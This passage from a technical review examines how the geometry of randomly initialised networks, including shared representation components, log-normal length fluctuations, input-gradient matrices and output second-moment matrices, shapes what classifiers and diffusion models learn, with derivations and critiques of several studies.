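In the larger GPT-2 model, the most frequently chosen token was the same at every sequence length, token 23,062 for one seed and token 20,694 for the other. Li and colleagues describe this preference for one token as robust across architectures, but the LLaMA-style results support this only weakly. By chance alone, the most frequently chosen token would be chosen four or five times in 10,000. In the LLaMA-style models it was chosen six to nine times, and it changed with the sequence length. A likely reason for the weaker preference is that LLaMA models use SwiGLU, whose output has no positive mean at initialisation.

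The randomly initialised GPT-2 models predict some tokens far more often than others because their final representations of different sequences have a shared part. Across 100 random models, the token whose output weights best matched the average final representation was also the most frequent prediction in 76% of cases. Moderate similarity between representations is enough to produce an extreme bias, because the shared part adds a random amount to each token's score, and the largest of 50,000 such amounts is about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. At $\rho = 0.46$, the similarity measured in the 12-layer model, a rough calculation suggests that the model predicts that token for about 4% of all sequences. Traces of this bias survive training and can help identify a model's origin.

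### Feedforward layers start the contraction and attention amplifies it

To find the source of the shared part, Li and colleagues removed one kind of layer at a time from the 12-layer GPT-2 model and fed the model random Gaussian vectors in place of embeddings. The average similarity between the last-token representations of different sequences was 0.46 for the full model, 0.25 with feedforward layers only and 0.0001 with attention only. The attention-only model also did not favour particular tokens.

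The feedforward layers use GELU, which is almost linear near zero. Layer normalisation raises the standard deviation of its inputs from about 0.011 to 0.55, where the curve is clearly asymmetric. Calculating from the GELU formula, a single layer gives orthogonal inputs a similarity of about 0.11 when the standard deviation is 0.55, but only 0.0001 when it is 0.011.

A simplified model explains the amplification. Pass $T$ independent random tokens through one ReLU layer, so that their vectors, scaled to length 1, have inner product $1/\pi$ with one another and with the tokens of any other sequence. Then let attention replace the last token by the plain average of all $T$ tokens, as nearly uniform attention weights would. The average has squared length

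$$\frac{1}{T^2}\left(T + \frac{T(T-1)}{\pi}\right) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{T}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\right),$$

because the individual parts partly cancel. The inner product of the averages of two different sequences is still $1/\pi$. Dividing gives the similarity

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \frac{T}{T + \pi - 1},$$

which is 0.98 for $T = 128$. The simulation of Li and colleagues gave the same value, while a second ReLU layer in place of attention gave only 0.49.

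If the tokens start with similarity $\rho$ instead of $1/\pi$, the similarity after averaging over $T$ tokens is $\rho T/(\rho T + 1 - \rho)$. This is zero for $\rho = 0$, so uniform attention cannot create similarity between independent sequences. But a similarity of 0.01 becomes 0.91 after averaging over 1,024 tokens, which is consistent with the stronger preferences on longer sequences. The full model contracts far less than this formula implies, because its skip connections preserve the tokens' individual parts.

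### Random lengths in deep, narrow networks

Networks initialised with different seeds favour different outputs, whatever their width. Other differences between networks grow with depth and disappear as the layers widen. The simplest of these is the difference in the length of the feature vector.

In a ReLU network without biases and with weight variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the width, each layer multiplies the squared length by an average of $n$ independent terms $2\phi(u)^2$, with $u$ standard normal. Each term has mean 1 and variance $4 \cdot \tfrac{3}{2} - 1 = 5$, so the factor has mean 1 and variance $5/n$. The logarithm of the factor has nearly the same variance, but its mean is about $-5/(2n)$, because the logarithm penalises a drop more than it rewards an equal rise. Over $d$ layers the logarithms add up, which gives

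$$\ln\frac{\|h_d\|^2}{\|h_0\|^2} \approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2},\, \beta\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{5d}{n}.$$

*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves the corresponding result for the input-output Jacobian applied to a fixed vector. For linear networks, the constant is 2 instead of 5.

With 20 layers of width 100, $\beta = 1$. The average squared length is unchanged, but the median is 0.61 times the starting value, and the middle 95% of networks range from 0.09 to 4.3 times that value. The infinite-width theory predicts a ratio of exactly 1 for every network. Widening the layers at fixed depth sends $\beta$ to zero, whereas adding layers at fixed width makes it grow without limit, so the order of the two limits matters. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, develops a general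 theory of corrections to the infinite-width results, which requires the ratio of depth to width to be small. According to *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026), the corrections build up sooner in recurrent networks, becoming important after about $\sqrt{n}$ steps, because these networks reuse one matrix.

*The Future is Log-Gaussian* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2021) extended the formula to networks with skip connections. If skip and branch have equal strength and their squared scales sum to 1, $\beta$ is about $2.25\,d/n$, plus corrections because the skips correlate the layers. By the same formula, branches scaled by $1/\sqrt{L}$ beside an unscaled skip add only about $4/n$ to $\beta$ in total, however many blocks $L$ the network has.

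In simulations at width 100, the infinite-width prediction was already clearly inaccurate at a depth-to-width ratio of 0.1. The network's output is approximately a Gaussian vector times a random scalar. Its coordinates are uncorrelated, but they tend to be large in magnitude in the same networks because they share that scalar. The output second-moment matrix does not capture this dependence, because it is a multiple of the identity with or without the shared scalar.

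Similar fluctuations affect the neural tangent kernel. *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) measured how much the kernel varied in convolutional networks over 1,000 initialisations per image. The variation grew with the ratio of depth to number of channels on the edge of chaos and in the chaotic phase, but not in the ordered phase.

### Typical networks and rare ones

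When random factors multiply, a few exceptional networks can dominate the average. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives the example of a distance that each layer multiplies by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean distance over all networks stays the same, but in most networks the distance shrinks by about 1% every two layers. The mean doesn't fall because in a few networks 1.1 comes up unusually often, and their distances become large enough to offset the rest.

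The distance between two nearby inputs behaves in this way, which Caesar uses to explain a disagreement about where the edge of chaos lies in networks of finite width. Calculations of averages over networks had shown no shift, but the boundary had appeared at larger weight variances in simulations. The typical distance does need a larger weight variance to stay constant, by about $8/n$ for tanh with a bias variance of 0.05.

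The difference is large enough to affect training. In tanh networks of width 64 on the infinite-width boundary, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 of its value at the output, compared with 0.83 on the corrected boundary. A practitioner trains one network, so the median is a better guide here than the mean, which is easier to calculate.

### Estimating a matrix by sampling

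Each sample of the output second-moment matrix should come from a new random network. With more probes through the same network, the estimate converges to that network's own matrix, including its bias toward particular outputs, rather than to the average over networks.

The number of networks needed depends on the accuracy required and on $\beta$. If an output coordinate is a Gaussian number times a random length, as in deep ReLU networks, the relative variance of its square is $3e^{\beta} - 1$. Estimating one diagonal entry to within 1% (one standard error) then takes about 20,000 networks when the layers are very wide, 72,000 at $\beta = 1$, and 4.4 million at $\beta = 5$, the value for 100 layers of width 100.

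Eigenvalues need more care than single entries, because sampling noise makes even an isotropic matrix look anisotropic. With $D$ outputs and $M$ independent Gaussian samples, the estimated eigenvalues of the identity spread from about $(1 - \sqrt{D/M})^2$ to $(1 + \sqrt{D/M})^2$. With the million networks of Floros and colleagues, they range from 0.97 to 1.03 for 16-by-16 grey images and from 0.89 to 1.11 for 32-by-32 colour images. With 10,000 networks, the range for the colour images would be 0.2 to 2.4, a twelvefold spread due to sampling noise rather than architecture.

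Memory is another limit, because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 outputs, and the full matrix would take about 155 gigabytes in single precision. The block forms for convolutional and transformer layers ease both limits. When a transformer ends in a linear layer, for example, it is enough to estimate the token matrix $A$, and each random network gives one sample of $A$ for every number in a patch.

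Estimating a kernel takes fewer random networks, because each entry is already an average over neurons. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) used only 16 networks, each 256 layers deep and 65,536 neurons wide, and averaged over neurons as well as networks.

The sample should also come from a single initialisation scheme. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) followed documents through 156 untrained transformers that differed in architecture, scheme, weight scale and seed. At small scales the tokens of a document mostly collapsed together with depth, while at large scales most networks drifted towards noise, where different documents became hard to tell apart. An average over small-scale and large-scale networks would therefore not describe either group.

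## Classifiers: which input directions training can use

Suppose one fixed pattern in grey images of 32 by 32 pixels identifies the class without error. Logistic regression, a single linear layer, learns the pattern from 10,000 noisy examples. ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections, classifies photographs far better but learns only some such patterns from the same number of examples. The untrained network's input-gradient matrix largely predicts which ones.

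### A simple task with a hidden direction

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues generated each image as

$$x = y\,v + w,$$

where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $v$ is a pattern of length 1. The noise $w$ has standard deviation 3 in every direction perpendicular to $v$. The component of $x$ along $v$ gives the label with certainty, but it makes up only about one part in 9,000 of the image's squared length.

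In one experiment, LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet were each trained on a series of datasets, one for each wave pattern in the Fourier basis. All the networks except LeNet reached nearly 100% training accuracy on every dataset, but they did well on new images only for certain frequencies, because on the other datasets they had fitted the noise. When the noise was removed, the three larger networks generalised at every frequency. Removing the pooling layers, which produce much of the structure in the input-gradient matrix, also made accuracy nearly equal across frequencies.

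### Neural anisotropy directions

An architecture's neural anisotropy directions are perpendicular input directions, ranked by how easily the network separates data along them. Testing random directions does not reveal them. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the experiment with random patterns, accuracy was about the same for most patterns, presumably because a random pattern mixes easy and hard directions in similar proportions.

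Their alternative ranks directions without training. Take two inputs, $x$ with label $+1$ and $x+v$ with label $-1$. To tell them apart, a network must give them different outputs, and for small $v$ the difference is approximately $v^\top \nabla_x f(x)$. Its average square over random weights is $v^\top G v$, where $G$ is the input-gradient matrix. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also bound how fast a training step can change the squared difference, and the bound shrinks with $v^\top G v$. This implies that learning is slow at first along directions where $v^\top G v$ is small. Because it is only an upper bound, it doesn't imply that learning is fast where $v^\top G v$ is large, so the ranking still needed an experimental test.

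The directions are the principal components of the input gradients of many random networks, with each gradient estimated at one point. Exact derivatives gave poor results, so the estimates use the change in output between two inputs 200 units apart along each coordinate, which smooths over small fluctuations in the function.

With $v$ set to each direction in turn, test accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last. It had not fallen steadily with frequency, so the ranking captures more than a preference for low frequencies. Accuracy dropped earlier and more steeply in networks whose eigenvalues decayed faster. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the best of these networks on photographs, had the strongest bias. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons generalised perfectly in every direction.

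A low rank makes a direction expensive to learn, but not impossible. With enough training examples, ResNet-18 generalised perfectly wherever the pattern lay.

### The same directions in photographs

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 test whether the ranking matters for real images. In the first, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added a code for the class to every training image but not to the test images. They replaced each training image's components along two neighbouring anisotropy directions with small values of $\pm 0.05$, using the signs and colour channels to encode the class. When the code lay along the first directions, ResNet-18 relied on it and did very badly on the test images, but when it lay along the last directions, test accuracy was almost unaffected.

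The second experiment reversed the order of each image's coefficients in the basis of anisotropy directions, so the coefficient for the strongest direction moved to the weakest. This transformation preserves all distances between images, so it loses no information. The convolutional networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower than on the original images.

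A fully connected network with Gaussian weights would do equally well on both versions. Rotating every input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weight vectors, and rotation doesn't change their Gaussian distribution. Gradient descent's updates also rotate with the data. This argument is stronger than isotropy of the input-gradient matrix at initialisation because it covers all of training.

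### Two circles in a plane

Movahedi and colleagues asked whether the bias extends to tasks that no linear boundary can solve. They placed two classes on two concentric circles in a plane, with Gaussian noise in the other input dimensions. A classifier has to identify the plane and learn a closed boundary between the circles.

A sufficiently wide fully connected network learned the boundary in any plane, as the rotation argument predicts. ResNet18 seldom learned it in a randomly oriented plane. In a cleaner comparison, one axis of the plane was fixed along a direction in which the input-gradient matrix is strong, and the other axis was varied. When the second axis was also strong, networks with different random seeds all found a circular boundary. When it was weak, the networks missed the signal along that axis, reduced their training loss by fitting noise in other directions and failed on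 new data.

### How the matrix changes when training starts

Movahedi and colleagues explain these results by the way the input-gradient matrix changes during training. Their central formula is $GSG$, where $S = \sum_\mu x_\mu x_\mu^\top$ sums the outer products of the training inputs. (They call it the unnormalised data covariance.)

A small linear model shows where the formula comes from. Let a fixed matrix $\Phi$ act on the input before a random trainable layer, so that $f(x) = \theta^\top \Phi x$ with weights of mean 0 and variance 1. The input gradient is $g = \Phi^\top\theta$, and its average outer product is $G = \Phi^\top\Phi$. Gradient descent with very small steps on half the squared error changes $\theta$ at the rate $-\Phi(Sg - r)$, where $r = \sum_\mu y_\mu x_\mu$ contains the labels. Multiplying by $\Phi^\top$ gives

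$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -G\,(Sg - r).$$

At the start $g$ averages to zero, so the label term drops out of the average of $gg^\top$, which changes at the rate

$$-GSG - GSG = -2\,GSG .$$

The matrix $G$ appears on both sides of $S$ because the outer product contains the gradient twice. In the toy network that doubles the first input coordinate, $G$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. For the inputs $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,-1)$,

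$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad GSG = \begin{pmatrix} 96 & 8 \\ 8 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first coordinate's share of the data is twice the second's, but its share of the change is 32 times the second's. If $G$ had a zero eigenvalue, $g$ would never move along the corresponding eigenvector, whatever the data or labels.

Movahedi and colleagues prove two versions of the result for networks with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. For a fully connected ReLU network, the initial change becomes proportional to $S$ as the width and the input dimension grow, which is the formula $GSG$ with an isotropic $G$. The proof assumes that the share of neurons active for both a probe and a training input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, although the share can't exceed one half. Correcting this changes the constants but not the conclusion for image data. For a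 linear convolutional layer followed by global average pooling, the initial change becomes proportional to $GSG$ as the number of channels grows. They conjecture that the initial change is strongly correlated with $GSG$ in any architecture.

### The minus sign

In both proofs, the change has a minus sign. The sign does not appear in the theorems because they compare matrices by the absolute value of their cosine similarity. It means that the average gradient at first shrinks along the directions in which the data vary most, because training removes the random function that the network started with.

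A linear model with two inputs and no filter can be solved exactly. Let $S$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and let the label equal the second coordinate. The input-gradient matrix starts as the identity and stays diagonal, with entries

$$e^{-8t} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-2t} + (1 - e^{-t})^2 .$$

At $t = 0.01$ the two entries are 0.92 and 0.98, so the first has fallen about four times as far as the second, as expected from $S$. This early change depends only on the data. By the end of training the entries are 0 and 1, and the matrix depends only on the labels.

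In the model with a filter, what the network learns from the labels also passes through $G$, because the label term in $dg/dt$ is $Gr$. But its contribution to the average of $gg^\top$ grows only in proportion to $t^2$. The equation for $g$ therefore gives a better reason to expect a lasting bias than the theorems about the first instant do.

The sign also complicates the experimental support, because subtracting a multiple of $GSG$ from a matrix can never make it more similar to $GSG$. Movahedi and colleagues trained networks to separate animals from other objects in CIFAR-10 and found that the cosine similarity between the current input-gradient matrix and $GSG$ rose early in training. They read this as confirmation, but the rise must come from training steps after those the theorems cover. For LeNet, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), the matrix was also much more similar to $GSG$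 than to $S$ alone, whereas for a fully connected network the two similarities were almost identical.

Their benchmark for a significant similarity, 0.02, is also lenient. It is the typical value for two random vectors with 3,072 entries, but second-moment matrices can't have a negative cosine similarity, and unrelated ones often score well above 0.02. The gap between $GSG$ and $S$ is more convincing evidence.

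### The geometric invariance hypothesis

The geometric invariance hypothesis extends the conjecture to all of training. Under this hypothesis, the input-gradient matrix changes only within the directions where $GSG$ has large eigenvalues, so a direction that is weak in the untrained network stays weak. Movahedi and colleagues add that this is a matter of degree, and the matrix changes more slowly in directions with smaller eigenvalues.

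Their most direct test used artificial data with random labels. One dataset had a covariance proportional to $G$, so the inputs varied most where the network was most sensitive. The other's covariance had the same eigenvectors with the eigenvalues in reverse order. On the reversed data, the input-gradient matrix of the convolutional networks and the ViT hardly changed during training. The formula predicts a large difference between the two datasets. If $G$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, for example, the largest eigenvalue of $GSG$ is 1 for the matched data and 0.001 for the reversed data.

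Training accuracy was also lower on the reversed data with 10,000 examples, but the gap closed as they increased the dataset to 100,000. More examples meant more training steps, and the gap came back when they enlarged the batches to keep the number of steps fixed. They conclude that long training can move a network far enough from its initialisation to overcome the initial bias, at least in fitting the training data.

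### Labels placed along successive eigenvectors

Movahedi and colleagues next tested generalisation. They kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced the labels with a function of each image's component along one eigenvector of $GSG$. The function thresholded the component itself, its square or a sine wave of it. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy fell as the eigenvalue got smaller, and it began to fall at larger eigenvalues for the more complicated functions.

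An eigenvector of $GSG$ can be weak simply because the images vary little along it, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. A second version used Gaussian inputs with roughly equal variance in every direction and took the eigenvectors from $G$ alone. The fully connected network then did equally well in all directions, while LeNet, ResNet18 and the ViT still did worse along weak ones. The pattern held for ResNet18 at learning rates from 0.001 to 1.0, and for a LeNet with as many training examples as weights.

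The second version also has a weakness, because the strength of its correlation between the eigenvalues and the generalisation gap is partly a result of tuning. To estimate $G$, Movahedi and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU and drew the probes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. They chose this range because it gave the best correlation in this same experiment. The contrast with the fully connected network is harder to explain by tuning, because an isotropic matrix has no ranking to tune.

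### A simple cue against a complicated one

According to the simplicity bias hypothesis, networks prefer the simplest feature that predicts the label. Movahedi and colleagues gave networks two cues, each sufficient to classify the data. The first was linear, with the label setting the sign of the input's component along a direction $u_1$. The second was a pair of circles in a plane where $G$ is strong, with the label setting the radius.

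When $u_1$ was also strong, the networks used only the linear cue and did no better than guessing when tested on the circles alone. As $u_1$ moved to weaker eigenvectors, the networks relied increasingly on the circles, although the circles require a more complicated boundary. Simplicity predicted the choice only when both cues lay in directions of similar strength.

### Removing features and images

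If a network can't use weak directions, removing them from the data should have little effect on its accuracy. Movahedi and colleagues took directions in which the images vary a lot but $G$ is small, and projected them out of the training and test images. Test accuracy fell less than when they removed random directions that accounted for a similar amount of variation.

They also scored each whole image $x$ by $\hat{x}^\top G \hat{x}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the image rescaled to length 1, and discarded the lowest-scoring ones before training on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, for random removal and then for removal by score.

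| Network | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 61.7, 62.5 | 56.6, 58.5 | 52.4, 53.5 | 45.1, 45.9 |
| ResNet18 | 75.8, 77.0 | 71.8, 73.2 | 65.1, 66.2 | 52.4, 54.4 |
| ViT | 57.5, 58.4 | 51.5, 52.2 | 45.5, 46.5 | 35.6, 36.2 |

Choosing images by score beats random removal in every column, but never by more than 2 percentage points. With half the data removed, ResNet18 reaches 73.2% with the score and 71.8% with random removal. Randomly removing 40% gave 73.9%, so choosing by score helped about as much as adding 3,300 random images from the full set of 50,000. The score doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't measure whether an image's strong components help to identify its class. Movahedi and colleagues did not try scores computed from a different architecture's matrix, so the gain may come from a property of the images that would help any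 network.

### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence best supports the claim that convolutional networks with pooling need more data to learn a class difference that lies along a weak direction of their initial input-gradient matrix. The fixed-filter model explains why, and experiments with several architectures on both linear and nonlinear tasks support the claim. The stronger claim, that training can never use the weak directions, has been proved only in special cases such as the fixed-filter model. A ResNet-18 learned every direction when given enough examples, which is evidence against a strict reading of the stronger claim.

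The networks were also small, with a few million weights at most, and the photographs came from CIFAR-10. Movahedi and colleagues left normalisation layers out of most of their experiments on real images, although networks in practical use almost always have them. They estimated the matrix from 10,000 networks at initialisation but only 25 during training, so the later estimates are much noisier.

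*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) tests a related claim about the data's part of the formula, rather than repeating these experiments. It analyses two-layer linear networks on data with extra variance in one direction. The extra variance reduced test error when that direction matched the one that determined the labels, and gave no benefit when the two were perpendicular.

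The input-gradient matrix also leaves out how a network computes its function. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) considers labels that depend on a single input direction. Every network that fits them exactly has the same matrix, even if its hidden neurons point in quite different directions.

Two studies of hidden representations give different impressions of how long the initial state matters. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how far pairs of models agree on the local geometry of their representations. The overlap averaged 0.54 between untrained models from different architecture families, but 0.19 between pretrained and untrained models. Training therefore replaces most of the initial local structure.

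The initial structure can still influence the result of training. In *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026) briefly trained a network, without labels, to match how similarly a second, random and frozen network represented different inputs. They then discarded the second network and trained the first as usual. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shallow networks aligned with deeper ones gained up to about four percentage points of accuracy over ordinary networks with the same total training time. Alignment with a random network of the same architecture had little effect, which suggests the gain came from the deeper architecture and not from the extra stage of training.

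Subramaniam and colleagues explain the effect through the kernel. If the last layer starts at zero, the first training step changes the outputs by the kernel times the error signal, so the initial similarities determine which examples influence one another. This supports the idea that initial geometry has lasting effects, but it isn't direct evidence about input directions.

The link between large eigenvalues and good learning may also be specific to classifiers, since Floros and colleagues conjecture the opposite for diffusion models.

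## Diffusion models: which output directions are learned well

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$, scaled by a noise level $\sigma$, to a real image $x$, and the network learns to recover the noise from the mixture. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the trained network many times while lowering the noise level. In the notation of Floros and colleagues, training minimises the average of

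$$\Big\| f(x + \sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} \Big\|^2 .$$

Many pairs of image and noise can add up to the same noisy image, so the best possible output is the average of $-\epsilon/\sigma$ over all such pairs. This average equals the score, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images.

A diffusion model outputs a whole image, rather than a few label scores like a classifier. Its output second-moment matrix therefore has one row per pixel value, and each eigenvector is an image.

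### Score anisotropy directions

Floros and colleagues (ICML 2026) define an architecture's score anisotropy directions as perpendicular output directions, ranked from best to worst by how well the network generates data along them. They conjecture that these directions are the eigenvectors of the untrained network's output second-moment matrix, ordered from the smallest eigenvalue to the largest. If so, the network should best model data along the directions in which its untrained output is smallest.

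The conjecture came from an experiment that did not use the matrix. Each dataset consisted of 16-by-16 greyscale images, all Gaussian multiples of one fixed pattern $v$, so the data had the distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, 256\,vv^\top)$. Floros and colleagues trained U-Nets separately on each pattern in several standard bases, including single pixels, waves and localised blocks. They trained five networks per pattern, so each basis of 256 patterns required 1,280 networks.

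They scored each network by a Wasserstein distance between generated and real images. They projected both sets onto a line, sorted the projections and compared them in order, then repeated this for 16,384 lines and kept the largest distance. The U-Net did badly on low-frequency waves and better on patterns confined to a small area. This reverses the usual finding that networks adapt more easily to low frequencies.

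### The linear theorem

Theorem 1 of Floros and colleagues covers a linear network $f(x) = \Phi\Theta x$ at a single noise level, where training changes $\Theta$ and $\Phi$ stays fixed. The blurring step from the coin-toss network is an example of $\Phi$, for which $\Phi\Phi^\top$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The data are drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, vv^\top)$, where $v$ is an eigenvector of $\Phi\Phi^\top$.

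The best network multiplies the part of its input along $v$ by $-1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and every other part by $-1/\sigma^2$. It has to get all of these factors right, because the noise has a component in every direction. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the average error along eigenvector $j$ by

$$1 - 2\eta\,\lambda_j\,(\sigma^2 + s_j),$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the eigenvalue and $s_j$ is the variance of the data in that direction, which is 1 along $v$ and 0 elsewhere. For $\sigma = 1$ and the blurred network, the values of $\lambda_j(\sigma^2+s_j)$ are as follows.

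| Data lie along | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| the strong eigenvector | 18 | 1 |
| the weak eigenvector | 9 | 2 |

The smaller number in each row determines how long training takes. Training is slightly faster when the data lie along the weak eigenvector, because they add variance in the direction that is learned most slowly. In a larger network, only data along the weakest eigenvector have this advantage. For data along any other eigenvector, the slowest rate is $\sigma^2$ times the smallest eigenvalue, so convergence hardly depends on the direction of the data. The advantage disappears if two eigenvectors share the smallest eigenvalue. It should therefore be absent in a diffusion transformer with a linear last layer, where every eigenvalue occurs at least as often as there are numbers in a patch.

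Random training examples add a much stronger effect. Even the best network can't separate data from noise along $v$, so it keeps making errors there. In the other directions its input is pure noise, so its errors are zero. The remaining error passes backwards through $\Phi^\top$ to the weights, which multiplies its average squared size by $\lambda_i$, the eigenvalue for $v$. The covariance of the gradient at the optimum is therefore proportional to $\lambda_i$.

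One can calculate how far this noise keeps the network from the optimum. With a small learning rate and one example per step, each entry of the error matrix in the row for $v$ ends up with a variance of about

$$\frac{\eta\,\lambda_i}{\sigma^2(\sigma^2+1)} .$$

In the blurred network, the squared error is nine times as large for data along the strong direction as for data along the weak one. Floros and colleagues saw the same two stages in a five-dimensional simulation. At first only the weakest direction stood out, and later the error settled at levels that depended on the eigenvalue.

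The second stage depends on the training setup, since the error is proportional to the learning rate. Averaging the weights over many steps, a common practice, would also reduce the error. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), which introduced the diffusion transformer (DiT), reports all its results for averaged weights.

The theorem also doesn't support the stronger claim in Floros and colleagues' discussion that the anisotropy directions determine the order in which a network learns features. In the table, the error along the data shrinks at rate 18 for the strong direction and 2 for the weak one. So the linear network learns strong directions first but ends up less accurate on them.

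### The probability bound

For nonlinear networks, Floros and colleagues use a probabilistic argument instead of this calculation. Suppose that the output of a random network is the score of some density. A small step along $v$ leaves the region of likely images if the log-density changes abruptly in that direction, and stays inside if it barely changes. The Markov bound from the first section, $v^\top G v/\gamma^2$, bounds the probability of an abrupt change, and it is smallest along eigenvectors of $G$ with small eigenvalues. The likely images of a typical random network should therefore extend along these directions, and data placed along them should be easiest to model.

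The inequality is exact, but the conclusion about learning is a heuristic. An upper bound can rank directions differently from the probabilities it bounds. The argument also treats the output as the gradient of a log-density, which it usually isn't. For example, the random linear map $Wx$ is a gradient only if $W$ is symmetric. If the last layer's weights are distributed symmetrically about zero, $f$ and $-f$ are equally likely. If $f$ is the score of a density $p$, then $-f$ is the score of $1/p$, which cannot be normalised, so at least half of random networks are not the score of any density. The argument doesn't account for training.

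If the data are Gaussian with covariance $C$, the exact score is $-(C+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}$ times the noisy image, and its second-moment matrix is $(C+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}$. The eigenvalue in a direction where the data have variance $s$ is $1/(\sigma^2+s)$. For the one-pattern datasets at $\sigma = 1$, this is $1/257$ along the pattern and 1 in the other 255 directions. A well-trained diffusion model therefore has small outputs in the directions where the data vary most. An untrained network whose outputs are also smallest in those directions already has its output directions in the right order of size. This comparison doesn't show how fast the network learns.

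### Experiments on U-Nets and transformers

Floros and colleagues repeated the one-pattern experiment with the eigenvectors of each architecture's matrix. For the U-Net, the distance to the real data was smallest for eigenvectors with small eigenvalues and largest for those with large eigenvalues. The DiT results, for patches of 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 pixels, also supported the conjecture. These networks trained for 2,000 to 4,000 steps, compared with 100,000 or more in the experiments on real images, so the scores reflect quality after short training.

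In another experiment, the DiT was trained on two datasets, each a sphere in a three-dimensional subspace of the 256-dimensional image space. One subspace contained the first three anisotropy directions and the other the last three. The quality of the generated spheres differed consistently between the two subspaces across repeated runs, with everything else identical.

Real images vary in many directions at once, so Floros and colleagues define the alignment of a dataset with the network as

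$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[z^\top G\, z\big], \qquad z = Wx .$$

Here $W$ is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the images without changing the distances between them. The alignment is largest when $W$ maps the data's directions of variation, from greatest to least, onto the eigenvectors of $G$, from strongest to weakest. It is smallest when one of these orders is reversed. Floros and colleagues trained U-Nets on images transformed in each of these ways and on unchanged images, using 10,000 images each from MNIST (digits), CelebA-HQ (faces) and CIFAR-10 (photographs).

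Minimising the alignment gave substantially better Wasserstein distances on all three datasets. On MNIST, the U-Net trained on unchanged images often produced pictures with no digit, and the one trained with maximum alignment produced too many 1s. With minimum alignment, the samples approximated the data reasonably well. Distances were about as bad for unchanged images as for maximum alignment, and the difference may not be statistically significant. The distances were probably similar because photographs vary mostly in smooth patterns, which are also the U-Net's strongest output directions.

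The linear model suggests why the reversed pairing helps. For general data, the learning rate along eigenvector $j$ is still proportional to $\lambda_j(\sigma^2 + s_j)$. With eigenvalues 9 and 1, data variances 9 and 1, and $\sigma = 1$, pairing the larger eigenvalue with the larger variance gives rates proportional to 90 and 2. The reversed pairing gives 18 and 10, so the two directions are learned at more similar rates.

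| Pairing | $\alpha$ | Rate, strong direction | Rate, weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance on strongest direction | 82 | 90 | 2 |
| Largest variance on weakest direction | 18 | 18 | 10 |

Reversing the pairing brings the two rates much closer together, and the lower rate is five times what it was before. This explanation is an inference from the linear model, and Floros and colleagues do not test it.

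The rotation experiments used small networks, with 32 base channels, and a weak baseline that often failed to generate any digit. Floros and colleagues do not expect Wasserstein distances to track how good the images look. They ran the rotations only on U-Nets, so the evidence for transformers comes from the artificial datasets.

### Output layers that start at zero

Standard diffusion networks initialise the last layer to zero rather than at random. Peebles and Xie do this for the last linear layer of the DiT, and Meta's published code sets both its weights and biases to zero. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that the U-Net of Nichol and Dhariwal, which Floros and colleagues study, also has a zeroed final convolution. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) also initialises the last layer to zero, which makes the expected loss start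 at 1 for every noise level.

A network with a zeroed last layer returns zero for every input, so its output second-moment matrix is zero and no output direction is stronger than another. Floros and colleagues say they draw the weights from each architecture's "default initialization scheme" and do not mention zeroed layers. They report nonzero eigenvalues, so the networks they measured must have had a random last layer. They do not say whether the networks they trained also had one.

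Some score networks start the last layer with tiny random weights instead of zeros. The tiny weights shrink the eigenvalues but leave their order unchanged. The choice could affect training, since *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* suggests that a last layer near zero may keep the early steps smooth.

A zeroed last layer hides the structure of the features without removing it. Let $h_t$ be the feature vector of token $t$ in a transformer. One gradient step on the last layer changes the output for token $t$ by an amount proportional to

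$$-\sum_s (h_t \cdot h_s)\, e_s,$$

where $e_s$ is the error in the output for token $s$. The inner products $h_t \cdot h_s$ are the ones that make up the token matrix $A$, so the directions that are strong in a network with a random last layer are also the ones that change fastest when the last layer starts at zero. Theorem 1 permits a zero start as well, since it only requires that $\Theta$ average to zero.

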